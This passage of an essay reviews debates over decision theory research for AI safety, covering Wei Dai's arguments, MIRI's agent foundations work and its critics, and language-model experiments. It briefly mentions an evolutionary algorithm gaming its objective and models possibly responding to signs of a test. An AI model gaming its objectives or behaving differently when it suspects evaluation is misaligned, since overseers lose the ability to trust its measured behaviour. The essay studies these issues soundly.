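Cohen then questioned how the opponent would decide which agents to treat as CDT's offspring. Cohen argued that they can't include every agent created after a CDT agent existed, because some people have presumably followed CDT already. It also doesn't seem sensible to penalize an FDT agent because its builder had an ancestor who followed CDT. Yudkowsky said that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build. Cohen thought it could be almost anything, depending on which opponents the CDT agent expected to meet. If opponents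 were going to treat some kind of agent fairly, the CDT agent would build that kind. Another participant, Linda Linsefors, added that the successor might escape exploitation by hiding its origins.

These replies considerably weaken Yudkowsky's argument. If an opponent will judge the successor by how it behaves, then building a tough successor causes the opponent to offer better terms, so CDT recommends building one. Yudkowsky's argument requires an opponent that traces the successor back to the original agent and bases its policy on what that agent would have done. Such opponents may exist, but they would have to know much more than an ordinary bargainer does.

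Cohen's last reply was that the first unbounded AI could prevent anyone from building a rival. That would deal with rivals on Earth, but not with a distant civilization that already had its own AI. Yudkowsky thought developers could plausibly use CDT instead of a better theory in the first powerful AI if its task was limited, it couldn't freely modify itself, and it considered only a narrow range of possibilities. They would still need to understand the better theory to know which limits to impose.

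### Whether an AI could settle the matter itself

Dai's plan avoids this trap only if the AI can examine its decision theory from outside. An AI that asks which successor CDT recommends will get Son-of-CDT, but if it asks whether CDT is a good theory, it might reject CDT, as some human philosophers have. Dai made this distinction in a later discussion, which the LessWrong user Eli Tyre started by asking why MIRI had originally wanted to solve decision theory before building a self-improving AI. Dai wrote that he too was unsure why MIRI had not wanted the AI to solve it by doing good philosophy.

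He then found a 2012 comment in which Yudkowsky had given a reason. Yudkowsky thought it very unreliable to claim that a program would correctly answer a philosophical question its builders had no idea how to answer. He argued that such questions are hard because nobody knows what procedure would answer them, and that anyone who knew the procedure could probably carry it out with little computing power. He compared the proposal to a program that needs a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

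Dai asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that a single procedure could solve all philosophical problems. Dai wrote that without such a procedure, he couldn't see how researchers would solve every necessary problem in time, because each apparent advance revealed more problems and they had no good way to verify that it was an advance. Yudkowsky answered that a single procedure was very unlikely, although he admitted that science had turned out to be such a procedure for empirical questions. He added that problems always look much more complicated than their solutions, so there might still be only a few deep truths behind many confusions.

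Yudkowsky thinks philosophy is hard because people lack a procedure for doing it. Dai thinks they may have one, but carry it out very slowly and can't describe it. If Dai is right, more computation could help a great deal. But Yudkowsky's worry about reliability remains, since builders who can't describe the procedure can't easily tell whether they have put it into a machine.

Participants in Tyre's discussion also disagreed about whether there is a single answer for an AI to find. One thought decision theories were probably more like values than beliefs about the world, so intelligent agents need not end up with the same one. For instance, CDT and EDT agents would rewrite themselves into different kinds of agent. Developers might therefore want AIs that avoid acting on any decision theory people might reject on reflection, and that help people work out their own views.

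Another participant found this extremely implausible and asked whether greater intelligence would reliably lead an agent to cooperate with its copies. The answer was that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to do so, but only with copies whose behaviour its commitment could affect, which excludes any copy too far away for a signal to reach. The second participant accepted this and compared the situation to Bayesian reasoning. People with different priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, but someone who gives a hypothesis zero probability will never believe it. Similarly, agents might converge only within certain groups. The participant guessed, but was not confident, that all real minds would fall into one group.

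Current language models provide a little evidence both for and against convergence on one decision theory. More capable models tend to agree more with EDT, but this could be because they learn from much the same text. A short course of training on prisoner's dilemmas also moved Kimi towards CDT. If the outcome depends this much on training, an AI's eventual decision theory may reflect its starting point more than which theory is correct.

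Dai worried more about an AI doing bad philosophy and making a subtler mistake than about it choosing CDT or Son-of-CDT. For example, it might lose a commitment race by spending too long simulating another agent. Even if the AI later understood the mistake, it might be unable to undo it.

### How good AIs are at philosophy

Dai's approach therefore depends on AIs becoming good philosophers, and he doubts that this will happen by default. AI training relies on huge amounts of data or on quick, easily obtained feedback. A computer can provide that feedback in mathematics and programming by checking a proof or running a program, but not in philosophy. Dai has warned for years that AIs may speed up science and technology much more than philosophy. They could even set philosophy back if they became better at making bad arguments persuasive than at finding good ones. In a June 2026 interview with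 Forethought, he discussed whether this gap is inevitable.

On DTBench, for example, the best models correctly answer nearly all the questions about what each theory recommends, and those questions have an answer key. Nobody can write a key for the questions about which theory to follow, so models can't be scored or trained on them in the same way.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a personal impression that current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students in the subject. The essay is fairly optimistic, giving odds of about 60% that people could, in principle, build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. People, after all, acquired some philosophical ability as a by-product of general intelligence, without evolution selecting for it. AIs might do the same, and developers can also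 aim for it deliberately.

One of the essay's proposals relies on people's ability to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers would grade AIs' reasoning until some AIs surpassed them, and those AIs would then grade the next generation. In a separate Forethought episode, interviewer Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that excellent reasoners might never converge. Newcomb's problem is a good reason to take that possibility seriously, because able philosophers on both sides understand each other's arguments and still disagree.

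Dai's favourite plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs that reason differently, for example in how much weight they give to intuition or simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, then trust the best performer on questions without them. This might well work for some of philosophy but is less promising for decision theory. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can agree about the boxes, the predictor and how much each choice pays on average, so even a perfect record on factual questions would not show which of them chooses correctly.

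Dai thinks a risk remains even if people stay in charge of the conclusions. The number of arguments, counterarguments and replies grows exponentially, and nobody knows how many someone must examine to settle a question. AIs could produce more philosophy than people have time to read, while new technology could make the answers more urgent. People would then be tempted to let the AIs decide, or would decide badly themselves. Dai therefore considers it enormously risky to go through the transition to advanced AI without either solving metaphilosophy or building AIs that can reach correct philosophical conclusions on their own. He wants a pause in AI development now, partly to allow time for this work.

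Dai has also raised the opposite possibility, that AI could accelerate philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments as scientists do. He wrote that he was not sure what followed from this.

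## The dispute over agent foundations research

Several researchers who shared MIRI's worries about AI still doubted the value of its agent foundations work, which is theoretical research on reasoning and choice in idealised agents. They mostly agreed that existing decision theories were unsatisfactory, but were not convinced that better ones would make real AIs safer. Dai's post defends decision theory research on narrower grounds than MIRI did, so some criticisms of MIRI do not apply to it.

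### MIRI's case

MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the study of decision theory is necessary for aligning smarter-than-human AI with human interests. They considered testing insufficient and cited an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, meant to produce an oscillating circuit, instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They also argued that a superintelligent AI will meet situations its programmers never imagined, so the programmers need a theoretical reason to expect good decisions there. They thought that someone who can't say what the best decision is even in theory is probably not ready to build a system that looks for it in practice.

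They argued that neither CDT nor EDT provides such a theory. In one of their examples, a researcher who can perfectly predict a wealthy AI has written a virus that would cost the researcher and the AI $150 million each. The AI can stop the virus by paying the researcher $100 million within a day of its release. The researcher is cautious and will release it only if the AI is going to pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, which would not have happened if the AI had been going to refuse.

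Bensinger's *Comment on decision theory* (2018) gave a less demanding reason for the research. He wrote that puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination reveal holes in our understanding of good reasoning. With enough trial and error, engineers who didn't know probability theory might still build a machine that reasons about probabilities, much as evolution produced humans. But they would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which designs were promising or how safe a particular one would be, and they would struggle to trace faults to their causes. Bensinger also compared the research to working out the law of gravity, which is nothing like building a rocket but helps rocket engineers do much better.

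Bensinger quoted a more mathematical version from Soares, in which a function takes an AI's next action and returns how good the universe will be *if* the AI takes it. The AI has to find an action that scores highly, and decision theory is supposed to explain what the "if" means. CDT and FDT give the "if" different meanings in Newcomb's problem.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how badly an agent can go wrong when it reasons about what would happen if it made a given choice. The agent in their example can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It is a program that has access to its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 would leave it with more money, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

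This can fail because of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5. Both halves would then be true, the second because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

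Nobody would deliberately build an AI this way. But the mistake arises because the agent treats its own choice as one more fact to reason about, and any AI that can model itself might do that in some form. Demski and Garrabrant treat decision theory as one of four parts of the problem of how an agent can reason well when it is smaller than its environment and made of the same stuff. The other three are how such an agent models the world, builds a successor it can trust, and keeps its own components from working against it.

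### How Dai's case differs

Bensinger says MIRI is not trying to make AIs "decision-theoretic", and Dai likewise does not want to build a finished decision theory into an AI. Soares and Fallenstein were closer to the aim Dai rejects. They wanted to describe an ideal procedure that AI systems could approximate, although they did not expect anyone to run the ideal itself.

The two cases differ mainly in how much they depend on the research succeeding. Soares and Fallenstein consider that people may need robust AI decisions before the theory is ready, but they treat this as the pessimistic scenario. Dai more or less expects it, so his case relies on benefits that partial progress, or even failure, could provide.

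Dai said that Bensinger's comment had left out some uses of decision theory research, including the one concerning AI failures. That use was not entirely new to MIRI, since the blackmail example is such a failure, but MIRI put less weight on matching puzzles to failures. Soares wrote in 2017 that he expected the research to help in a general way with many failures, foreseen and unforeseen, and that there was usually no simple link between one open problem and one way for an AI to go wrong. Dai's version is easier to check, because someone can ask whether decision theory has helped anyone foresee a particular failure. The training experiment on Kimi suggests that it has.

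### Four arguments for the research

Much of the dispute was hard to follow because people defended the research for different reasons, which Rice and Manheim sort into four arguments. "Deconfusion" is MIRI's word for research that aims to make a subject clear enough to think about, whether or not it yields a design.

| Argument | What the research would provide | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
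| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that is useful for AI safety | The knowledge bears on a real risk |
| Deconfusion | A clearer idea of what agents are and how they reason | Even a rough theory helps people align AIs |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one AI from the ground up | Researchers can find such a theory, and builders can use it |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to forecast roughly what any AI will do | The theory covers even AIs whose inner workings nobody understands |

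The last three arguments also imply that the research is the most important kind of AI safety work and that alignment is hopeless without it, so they depend on rival approaches being unlikely to succeed. The incidental utility argument does not imply this, and Rice and Manheim leave it out of their diagram of how the arguments fit together because it supports a different conclusion.

They found several people at MIRI making the deconfusion argument. Demski had said that researchers would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, which precise specification requires. They found nobody at MIRI arguing for prediction, although critics sometimes attributed that aim to the institute. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, endorsed prediction as an aim.

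Rice and Manheim classify Dai's argument under incidental utility, which fits his statement that he was not comparing decision theory with other research. But they quote only the purpose he gives that concerns AI failures. The first purpose he lists, learning about the nature of philosophy, might support a stronger claim. Dai thinks it would be enormously risky to build advanced AI without either solving metaphilosophy or making AIs philosophically competent. If studying decision theory were one of the best ways to learn how philosophy works, that research would be urgent even if nobody ever found the right decision theory.

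That argument doesn't fit any of the four categories well, because the confusion it is meant to remove is about philosophy, not agents. It also assumes that we learn more about philosophy from decision theory than we would from ethics or the study of consciousness, which Dai has not defended. His first use is a strong argument for metaphilosophy but a much weaker one for decision theory. Some time after taking up decision theory, he added direct work on the questions in his first use to his research interests, which suggests that he did not consider decision theory the only good way to approach them.

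### Whether the theory would apply to real AIs

Rohin Shah, who works on the safety of machine learning systems, told Bensinger that the case made sense to him but that he would not switch to decision theory. He thought the first powerful AIs might not resemble the good reasoners that MIRI studied, and that researchers might not solve the problems in time anyway. He expected those AIs to be only somewhat more powerful than people, and thought aligning machine learning methods directly would be enough to make them safe. They could then help solve agent foundations before anyone built something much stronger.

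Shah's examples were AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and OpenAI Five, which plays a team video game. He said UDT had little to do with understanding either. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, agreed but pointed out that CDT, game theory and probability theory had a lot to do with how people build such systems. Filan thought the real question was whether the newer theories could be as successful and influential as those. Shah answered that this would surprise him if powerful AI came soon, but that he was unsure about longer timelines. Filan accepted that. He had mainly objected to the suggestion that advanced AIs won't use UDT because AlphaGo doesn't.

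The forum user gsastry suggested two reasons why MIRI might still expect its theories to apply. One was that an ideal reasoner could be like a Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine whose efficiency no real one can exceed. Shah was unsure whether such an ideal exists. Even if it does, he thought researchers were unlikely to find it, understand it and use it to improve machine learning before powerful AI arrived by other means.

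The other reason was that capable agents should be hard to exploit. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and can end up back where they started with less money. Shah agreed that advanced AIs would avoid this, and that it would become easier to describe them as maximizing some utility function. But he pointed out that the function need not be simple, and that the AI need not calculate the expected utility of every action. This seems right, and it limits what we can learn from ideal theories, because an AI can be hard to exploit and still have goals and habits of thought that no simple theory would predict.

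### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, expressed similar doubts in 2017 and estimated a probability of about 25% that the research would apply to early advanced AIs. He could find no case where a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI. The best-known attempt is AIXI, a formal ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. No computer could run it. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought inspiration was a much weaker argument than the one MIRI was making.

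Dewey also thought that if the research were very promising, more AI researchers would support it. Given both concerns, he estimated a 20% chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AIs, assuming they had done little other alignment research. He lowered this to 10% because he expected other work to go well. In particular, he was about 75% confident that training AIs to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was more promising than this research.

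Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test because it combined ideas the field already used. He preferred to compare the research to Claude Shannon's work on information, Alan Turing's on computation and Thomas Bayes's on probability. He also gave an example of a small early choice that caused lasting trouble. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start, and attackers were still exploiting the consequences decades later. These comparisons explain why early understanding would be valuable, but they don't show that this research would provide it. Theories that turned out as well as Shannon's are also much easier to name now than those that led nowhere.

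Dewey noticed a weakness in his own argument from lack of support. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication. He did not explain AI researchers' lack of interest the same way, because Open Philanthropy's reviewers seemed to have understood MIRI's papers and still thought the papers would do little to reduce risk.

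The philosopher Hilary Greaves has suggested a simpler reason for philosophers' lack of interest: nobody has written up UDT and its relatives as precisely as CDT and EDT. Some philosophers had also proposed similar ideas earlier. In McClennen's "resolute choice" (1990), for example, an agent carries out an earlier plan even when it would now prefer to abandon it.

Dewey still supported some of the research, because he thought a 10% chance was enough when few others were likely to fund it. He counted MIRI's disagreement with him as evidence, and thought 1% would have been far too low. He also thought MIRI was about the right size. Like Dai, he thought the research was worth doing but did not argue that it should be the top priority.

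### Whether there is a theory to find

In a 2018 essay, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned the outlook behind the research, a view he called "realism about rationality." He suspected that intelligence is less like momentum, which physicists can define in a short equation, than like evolutionary fitness, which depends on countless details of an organism's body and surroundings. If so, a neat theory of ideal reasoning may not exist, or may leave out most of what matters.

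Demski replied, in a passage Rice and Manheim quote, that he did not believe in a true rationality or a true decision theory either. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused, and AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while people remained so confused about what they meant by intelligence and agency. This is a good defence of deconfusion but not of precise specification, which needs an exact theory. Ngo also argued that other research, including work on machine learning safety, removes confusion. Demski did not explain in his reply why agent foundations would do this better.

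The objection is weaker against Dai, because he says the research might reveal whether realism about rationality is true. If people repeatedly failed to find a correct decision theory, that would be weak evidence against realism, since a correct theory might exist but be very hard to find.

### Why decision theory in particular

Dai told the reader who pressed him on priorities that decision theory felt more tractable than other philosophical problems because clear progress is easier to recognize. The reader also asked whether thoughts about the replication crisis, the discovery that many published scientific results don't hold up, would count as AI safety work if philosophically useful. Dai said they were worth writing up if relevant enough, even indirectly.

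The argument about tractability also counts against decision theory research. If clear progress is easy to recognize, so is a lack of it, and decision theory does badly by that standard. Dai conceded in 2019 that progress was slow, and in 2023 he still listed seven problems as unsolved. The constraints may make bad theories easier to reject without making a good one easier to find.

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai later listed some of Yudkowsky's early influences on AI safety that he considers harmful. He said that he had perhaps not argued against them hard enough because he benefited from them, since the field treated decision theory, which already interested him, as centrally important. One reply was that decision theory and metaethics can't be separated, because a theory of agents has to explain both what they value and how they choose. That may be true, but it is a reason to study a broader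 subject than decision theory alone.

### Whether the research could do harm

In 2012 Dai wrote that he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help people build unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. He thought that an AI might need a roughly correct decision theory to work at all, and that AIXI would fail without one. A friendly AI would also need solutions to many other problems, so progress on decision theory alone might bring unfriendly AI closer. He preferred to wait until people could emulate human brains on computers or make themselves more intelligent.

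Another participant answered that decision theory was inseparable from the theory of friendly AI, and that abandoning it meant certain defeat. This person argued that if a catastrophe was coming anyway, it was worth bringing it slightly closer for a small chance of preventing it, and suggested working in secret. Dai thought secrets were very hard to keep and that even secret work might do net harm. When someone later asked why he was due to attend a MIRI workshop, Dai said that he was human, had conflicting motives, and was really curious where the participants would take decision theory.

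Companies have built very capable AIs by training neural networks on huge amounts of data, without anyone settling which decision theory is right. It now seems unlikely that progress on UDT would have brought these AIs much sooner, as he worried it might. The same fact also weakens the claim that the research is essential to building advanced AI, but not the claim that it is essential to building it safely.

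### Trained models and the 2018 predictions

Shah's prediction about the first powerful AIs looks mostly right so far. Developers built today's language models without specifying a decision theory, UDT or otherwise. These models learn from human writing and feedback, so they are also closer to what Dewey expected than to an agent designed from axioms.

Bensinger's description of flying blind fits these models too. Developers often find out how a model behaves by testing it after training. Anthropic had to question its models to learn which decision theory they favoured, and it still could not be sure that they weren't just responding to signs of a test. Shah himself said the worrying possibility was that people can build powerful AI without agent foundations but the result is a catastrophe. We know that people can build powerful AI this way, but the success of training is little evidence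 about whether the result will be a catastrophe.

The research can also reach language models through their training data, which includes published arguments about Newcomb's problem. Neither side discussed this possibility in 2018. In 2026 one commenter told Dai that he had missed an opportunity to instil particular decision theories in language models by writing online while the models were most malleable. Nobody has shown that such writing has much effect, but if it does, theorists may influence AIs without any developer setting out to apply their work.

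The later discussion that Eli Tyre started turned to what decision theory is useful for now. One participant said that it came up in nearly every conversation they had about AI safety or strategy. They added that someone who reasoned about CDT as economists do would make bad predictions about how copies of an AI coordinate. Another replied that this was a good argument for knowing the basics but not for inventing new theories, since people only need to know what the existing theories recommend to forecast what AIs will do.

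The first participant objected that smart people still disagree about these "basics", which have no formal description. They also denied that theorists understood ordinary cases any better than extreme ones. They said people study the extreme cases because those are often easier, as in mathematics.

The evidence from language models partly supports each side. The experimenters needed only the standard account of why CDT agents defect to predict that training on prisoner's dilemmas would push Kimi towards CDT. But Anthropic could not have noticed that Mythos 5 sometimes departs from EDT in the way FDT recommends without knowing about FDT. That theory now counts as basic, but MIRI introduced it only in 2017.

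Even the participant who defended new theory did not plan to work on it. They doubted that more thought would bring a quick breakthrough, although they would probably have invested in it if they had been in MIRI's position 15 years earlier. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It parted ways with its agent foundations team later that year. Independent researchers and small groups have continued the work, including Kosoy's laboratory CORAL and Alex Altair's group Dovetail.
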